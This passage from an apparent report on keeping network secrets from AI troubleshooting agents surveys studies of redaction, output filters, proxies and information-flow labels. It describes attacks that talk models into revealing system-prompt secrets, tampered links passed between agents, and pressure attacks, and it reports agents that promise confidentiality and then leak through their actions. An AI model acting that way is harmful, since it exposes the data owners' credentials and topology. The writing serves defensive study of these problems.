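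Maltz and colleagues had a person review suspicious lines and add rules to catch sensitive values that had been missed. This took fewer than five rounds over three months. A person would not have time to do this for an agent that reads new logs every few seconds.

### Recognising the network by its shape

An attacker can still identify the owner of a disguised configuration. Prefix-preserving substitution leaves the number of subnets of each size unchanged, so Maltz and colleagues considered an attacker who probes networks on the internet, estimates their subnet sizes and looks for a match. The places where a network connects to others could also serve as a fingerprint. The researchers declined to call their method secure for large backbone networks, whose connections outsiders can partly map. They thought it reasonable for networks behind firewalls, but left open how distinctive these fingerprints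 are.

ConfMask's false links obscure the network's topology, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with related data can attack basic k-anonymity. A model provider would rarely need any of these techniques to identify Marlow, because the account and bill are in Marlow's name. When the provider already knows who the customer is, disguise has to protect the configuration values and the network structure.

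### A language model as the redactor

A language model can recognise that "the tunnel is all they've got" reveals the topology, which fixed rules would miss. But the model must read the secrets to remove them, so using an outside model would disclose them to its provider. Running the model on Marlow's own machines avoids this, though secrets could then also appear in its output and logs.

An appendix to *GEPA* (2025), a paper on improving prompts automatically, includes an example in which a small model, Qwen3 8B, is used to rewrite private requests so that a stronger outside model can help without seeing anything sensitive. A user asks for a command to read data from a network device over SNMP and supplies the device's address, a username and passwords. The rewritten request contains none of these, but the reasoning before it repeats them all. A filter that checked only the outgoing request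 would miss them. The example is also part of Qwen3 8B's prompt, so the software would send the credentials to that model again with every later request.

Tran, Jaumard and colleagues (2026), working with Ericsson, built a redactor of this kind into a telecom help system, described in *Cross-Domain Query Translation for Network Troubleshooting*. It replaces topology details with stand-ins that preserve the structure, generalizes locations and removes personal details. On 10,000 generated scenarios, it masked 93.25% of the personal items, leaving about one in 15 exposed. Adding a second model to review the output did not change the masking rate.

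The paper's example shows that redaction can also add invented details. A doctor reports that data from a patient's heart monitor has stopped arriving. The redacted version removes the names and the address but adds that the patient is "post-op", which the original never mentioned. An invented medical detail may not mislead a network engineer much, but an invented interface or firewall rule could lead to a wrong diagnosis of the network fault. Redaction by fixed rules avoids this risk, though it can miss secrets.

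### The effect on diagnosis

No published study appears to compare how well an agent diagnoses network faults from original and disguised configurations. Tran and colleagues come closest. They scored how much of a request's meaning survived redaction, at 80 to 85 out of 100, but did not check whether redaction changed the diagnosis.

Evidence from general language tasks suggests that replacing sensitive values with substitutes harms model performance less than redacting them. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on original and disguised versions of 11 benchmarks in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. Replacing names with consistent labels lowered scores only slightly on several benchmarks, but by 22 to 47 percentage points on one that requires models to answer questions from supplied documents. In a smaller comparison on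 GPT-4o mini, methods that kept different names distinct did significantly better than redaction. Telling the model that its input was anonymised made no noticeable difference.

The large drop may not carry over to networks. Replacing an address such as 10.6.0.1 should cause a smaller drop than replacing "London", because a model's training data contains a great deal about London and nothing about that address. Software versions are an exception, because a model may recognise a known flaw in version 17.3 but could not do so if the version were replaced with "version1".

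Removing information can also make a model worse at troubleshooting. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on 231 troubleshooting scenarios. The best models almost always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, even though most of the extra text was irrelevant. A complete but disguised configuration might therefore work better for Marlow's agent than a short extract with the real addresses, but it would also show the model provider much more of the topology.

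## Limiting where the information can go

Even with narrow reads and disguised values, Marlow's agent works with the branch's address range, the payroll server's address and the firewall rule (items 7, 8 and 9). The engineer has to receive their real values, but the branch manager must not see them. The remaining controls apply to what the agent sends out. Some rely entirely on the model's judgement, while others work even when that judgement is wrong.

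### Telling the model to keep a secret

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, such as "never give firewall rules to branch staff". With detailed rules of this kind, one model in MCPHunt nearly stopped copying keys carelessly. In NetInjectBench, however, a safety prompt barely reduced forbidden topology queries.

Instructions are weakest against a persistent attacker. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, each of 363 models had to guard a 16-character string while an AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to talk the model into revealing it. The agent succeeded at least once with 296 of them. This doesn't show that those models would leak routinely, but a single leak is enough to expose a password. The paper advises developers to keep secrets out of standing instructions and to put critical checks outside the model.

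Indirect leakage is now a greater danger than direct requests for a secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) asked eight models for a secret number in five ways, from a polite question to a demand for the whole prompt, and the models refused all 160 requests. Decoders, which infer the secret from a model's other output, still detected leakage.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories after being told not to mention or hint at a certain word. A guesser then chose between two options, so chance was 50%. The guesser was right 78.1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.9% with GPT-5.4. When the models were told to avoid every association with the word, these figures fell to 25.0% and 8.8%. Scores so far below chance still carry information, because anyone who knew that GPT-5.4 was avoiding the word could reverse the guess and be right about 91% of the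 time. However, a guesser told to look for conspicuous avoidance scored only 42.9% with GPT-5.4.

An agent can also reveal a secret through its actions. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that use a web browser. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share a private fact, but it leaked the fact in 784 of them (56.7%). One agent, running Claude, noted that it would not tell a new site about the user's subscription, then opened that site's guide for Plus subscribers.

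### Filtering the output

An output filter checks text before anyone receives it, using the same methods that find leaks in test recordings. Pattern matching misses paraphrases here too, and a model used as the filter blocks some harmless text and lets some forbidden text through.

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, measured both errors in a system that answers questions from documents according to the user's role. Companies rarely share data for such tests, so the researchers used the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which a wizard may ask about the Fireball spell but not about a cleric's healing spells. The best of four small models made the right decision on 85% of 389 queries. Its published precision (0.87) and recall (0.91) imply roughly these counts:

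| | Should be blocked | Should be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| System blocked it | 238 | 35 |
| System allowed it | 23 | 93 |

The system therefore let through 9% of forbidden queries and blocked 27% of permitted ones. Two-thirds of the test queries were forbidden, whereas most of Marlow's replies would be harmless. If 50 of 1,000 replies contained something forbidden, a filter with these error rates would stop about 46 of them, miss four and hold back about 260 harmless ones. An engineer would have to read about 300 held replies to find the 46. A newer model would probably do better, but halving the error rates would still leave about 130 harmless replies held back.

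Lorenzo and colleagues also tried a static filter, an ordinary program that compares the user's role with a tag on each document. With the same model writing the answers, the filter was right 91% of the time, and the published figures imply that it missed about five of the 261 forbidden queries. It relies on the source document's tag rather than a guess based on the wording, so someone must first tag the documents correctly.

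### Outgoing connections and links

A proxy, a program that all of the agent's traffic must pass through, can block every destination that is not on an approved list. This kind of restriction stopped every attempt in Lan and colleagues' test. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed version in which an agent can reach nothing by default and each permission specifies a destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. Their position paper includes no measurements, and they acknowledge that rules about destinations alone do not stop an agent from disclosing too much to an approved service.

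This limit matters at Marlow because the ticket system has to be on the list and the branch manager reads the tickets. A search engine on the list would still receive R1's software version. Marlow could restrict the search tool to a product name and an error code, so that a query could not include an address or a rule.

The proxy also does not control the engineer's browser, which can still send data out through links and images in an answer. Marlow's chat window should therefore load no outside images, make only links to approved sites clickable, and remove any extra data after the page address in a link.

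An attacker can alter links before they reach the answer. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a trip planner made of several agents. The attacker changes only the booking links in a file that one agent passes to the next. The file still passes format checks, and the traveller ends up on a fake booking page. Checking where each link came from would catch the change.

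### Logs and traces

A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's run. Marlow needs traces to investigate leaks, but a full trace of the agent's work on the payroll ticket contains everything the agent read. The Azure SRE Agent flaw let outsiders watch such activity live.

Marlow can mask values before the trace reaches storage. With an entry such as "item 8 sent to ticket reply", an investigator could see what happened without the address being exposed to other readers. If programmers need full traces for debugging, Marlow can keep them in a separate store with few readers and delete them after two weeks, including any copies at a monitoring supplier. It should keep the masked record longer, because a company may learn of a leak months later.

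Searching for sensitive values to mask is unreliable for some entries. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a detector on values with a recognisable format, such as account numbers. Before tuning, it found 83.7% of them in logs but only 39.2% in the structured arguments of tool calls. For tool calls, Marlow would do better to mask every field known to hold a password or an address.

### Labels that follow the data

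Information-flow control attaches a label to data, updates the label as the data moves, and uses program code to check the label before any data leaves. At Marlow, the label can be a list of who may receive the data.

Suppose an outside contractor maintains R2 and asks the agent why the branch cannot reach payroll. The contractor is allowed to know about R2 but not about FW1.

1. **Labelling.** The tool server returns item 7, the branch's address range, with the label "engineers, R2 contractor". It returns item 9, the payroll rule, with the label "engineers". The labels depend on which device the data came from, and the model has no say in them.
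2. **Combining.** The model now has both items in its input. The surrounding program gives the whole input a label containing only the people on both lists, which leaves "engineers".
3. **Summarising.** The agent writes, "The branch has new addresses, but the firewall still admits the old ones." The summary contains no address, but it keeps the label "engineers", because the model had item 9 in its input when it wrote the sentence.
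4. **Checking.** The agent calls the tool that sends messages and names the contractor as the recipient. The program finds that the contractor is not on the label and blocks the call.

In symbols, for inputs 1 to n,

readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(input n),

where ∩ means "the people on both lists". The program allows a message only if every recipient is in readers(output). Rewording cannot remove a label, so the check also covers the paraphrases that a pattern filter misses.

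Removing only the restricted part of a message is harder than blocking the whole message. The program cannot separate out the harmless half of the summary, because the model wrote all of it with both items in its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open difficulty, because a model processes its input as one stream and developers must therefore decide which parts to label and track separately. Marlow could instead use a separate run, as for the branch manager's reply, that receives only R2's data and tells the contractor, "R2 has the new address range." That sentence has the label "engineers, R2 contractor" and passes the check.

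*SPA* (2026) describes an earlier system, FIDES, that works this way. FIDES keeps one combined label for everything the model has read, and checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments. A second label records how trustworthy the data is, so a stranger's text cannot lead to a sensitive action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, also describes a way to hide selected information from the model. At Marlow, the agent could attach FW1's rules to the engineer's report without the model reading them. The paper reports a modest drop in completed tasks on a standard set of injection attacks.

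### A test on personal assistants

Shim and colleagues, who built a system called FlowSeal, provide the clearest measurements of the method against a persistent questioner. They tested assistants that hold private facts, such as a medical diagnosis, rather than network data. The attacker is an outsider who writes to the assistant and does not hide instructions in documents the assistant reads for someone else.

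The baseline for comparison is an elaborate prompt that tells the model to verify who is asking and wait for the owner's consent. The researchers devised three attacks in which the request does not look like a request for information, and ran each attack three times on each of 105 scenarios, using DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Attack | What it might look like at Marlow | Items leaked with the prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
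|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | A contractor shares a half-finished network document and asks the agent to fill in its part | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | A contractor sends a mix of real and invented firewall rules and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split request | An email asks the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared document asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

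In the clean-up attack, the agent discloses sensitive information through the entries it leaves in place, without writing any itself. For the split request, the paper's text gives a starting rate of 38.5%, which does not change the conclusion. The shared-work result also held for two other models. Leakage fell from 59.2% to 1.9% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 61.9% to 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the elaborate prompt. With a simpler prompt, it completed 75.9% but leaked 31.8% of items in the shared-work attack. Another defence used a model to filter outgoing text without tracking where the text came from. With that filter, the assistant completed only 25.1% of harmless tasks and still leaked 62.2%.

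FlowSeal still relies on a model for some decisions. When labels would block a message to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked". This model does not see the attacker's conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate, but the researchers' proof of confidentiality holds only if the model makes no mistakes. It also receives the full text of the protected records, so Marlow would have to run it somewhere that is allowed to hold them.

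FlowSeal also blocks too much. When the owner of the data agreed to share it, only 32.7% of the items reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. This was mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often. At Marlow, a contractor might wait for an address that an engineer would have agreed to release.

### Changing the message for each recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a sanitiser for teams of agents that edits messages instead of blocking them. It detects possibly sensitive values, looks up whether the recipient is allowed to have each one, and encrypts, replaces, rewrites or deletes those that aren't allowed. They tuned it on 80 of their 485 scenarios and tested it on the other 405. Without a sanitiser, 96.7% of the forbidden values in the test remained readable by someone not entitled to them.

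| Method | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Deleting every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Deciding by recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The second column is less certain than the first because it rests on 303 permitted values from only ten scenarios. The paper also reports that 0% of them arrived when nothing was removed, which contradicts its own definition. A simple list of releasable fields, the same for every recipient, let through 29.81% of forbidden values and delivered every permitted one, so most of the advantage over blanket deletion came from having a list. Knowing the recipient matters when one person is allowed to see a value and another isn't, as with the payroll address at Marlow. In the tuning data, the simple list passed 50 of 2,092 forbidden values, and the recipient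 rule passed none.

Detection is the larger weakness, since 95.5% of the values that still got through had never been flagged. Facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as an internal assessment, got through 55.7% of the time. Labelling data at the source avoids this problem, because the tool server can label a line as coming from FW1 whether or not a detector would flag it as sensitive.

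### Hardening a network assistant

Developers can also repair an agent's code before anyone uses it. Shukla and colleagues built a pipeline that first traces the paths in the code from secrets to outputs. It then rewrites prompts, narrows what the tools accept and restricts where they can send data. Finally, it attacks the repaired agent and uses any successful attack to guide another repair, for up to ten rounds.

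One of the five test applications is a network agent that runs on GPT-4o and monitors a mobile network. It has access to a database password and the approximate locations of phones. It reads performance measurements, not router configurations. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against it.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for protected data | 0% | 0% |
| Basic attempt to bypass the agent's policy | 10.3% | 0% |
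| Attempt to replace its instructions | 13.2% | 0% |
| Urgency or safety pressure | 58.4% | 7.4% |

The paper's headline figure, a 91% reduction, compares 7.4% with 81.9%, the sum of the rates in the "before" column. Rates for separate kinds of attack do not add up to a meaningful total. For the pressure attacks alone, the reduction is 87%. Success rates in the other four applications fell to zero. The same four kinds of attack guided the repairs, so an attacker using a different kind might succeed more often.

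The hardened network assistant completed 91% of its normal tasks according to one of the paper's tables and 100% according to another. An adapted version of FIDES completed 90%, but it completed no tasks in two other applications, an email assistant and a tool for assessing job candidates. The adaptation may partly explain this, since FIDES lost little useful work in its own tests. Both applications also have to act on text from strangers, which strict labels are meant to prevent.

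### When a label may come off

Once Marlow's agent has read FW1's rules, everything it writes is labelled for engineers only, even "an engineer will fix this today". Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the design of agent systems and measured how far labels spread. The size of the system and how it divided tools among agents made a substantial difference, but no design fully prevented the loss of useful work, so something or someone eventually has to remove a label.

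A program can estimate which inputs influenced a message. *Sightline* (2026) used this method to remove 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, but it missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. At that rate, Marlow could expect about 39 such errors in 1,000 tickets, though not every error would expose a secret to the wrong reader.

A person can also approve a release. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), rules for such releases specify what may be released, who may release it, where and when. In the paper's own system, each approval applies to one sender, one recipient, the exact text and the version of the data behind it, and can be used only once. A model may block a release or refer it to a person but may not approve one. At Marlow, the engineer could approve the sentence "The fault is in the network, and a fix is due today" for this ticket. If the agent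 changed a word, it would need a new approval.

The engineer still has to notice what the sentence reveals. In Bhatt and colleagues' email example, Alice approved a draft containing a harmless-looking date that encoded her project's revenue. She could have seen from a label that the draft drew on restricted data, but not which word revealed it. Such warnings, like other approval requests, also have to be rare.

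### Running the model locally

Running the model on Marlow's own machines keeps the information from the model provider and any company that relays requests to it. This is a useful gain, given the breaches Dragos found at model hosts. Many network prototypes still depend on outside models. *AgentxGCore* (Santana and Dias, 2026), for example, tested its agent for mobile networks with Gemini and GPT models.

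Running a model locally can keep configurations in-house, but an early attempt was slow. *Large Language Models for Zero Touch Network Configuration Management* (Lira, Caicedo and da Fonseca, 2024) describes LLM-NetCFG, which turns plain-language requests into router configurations. The system ran Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Simple requests took five to seven minutes and complex ones more than ten. It correctly identified the type of 92.2% of 90 requests, a much easier task than writing a correct configuration.

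Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have improved greatly since then. The best are now only months behind the leading closed models, though they need far more hardware than Lira and colleagues used. Marlow would have to weigh the privacy gain against the cost of that hardware, and test whether the model it can afford resists hidden instructions as well as a leading closed model does.

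Local hosting does not limit what the other recipients can see. Ogundoyin and Ikram's locally run model still leaked a protected value in about six out of ten scenarios. If a local model pastes the contractor's rule into the payroll ticket, the branch manager can still read it. The traces also stay on Marlow's servers, where Marlow alone is responsible for masking and deleting them.
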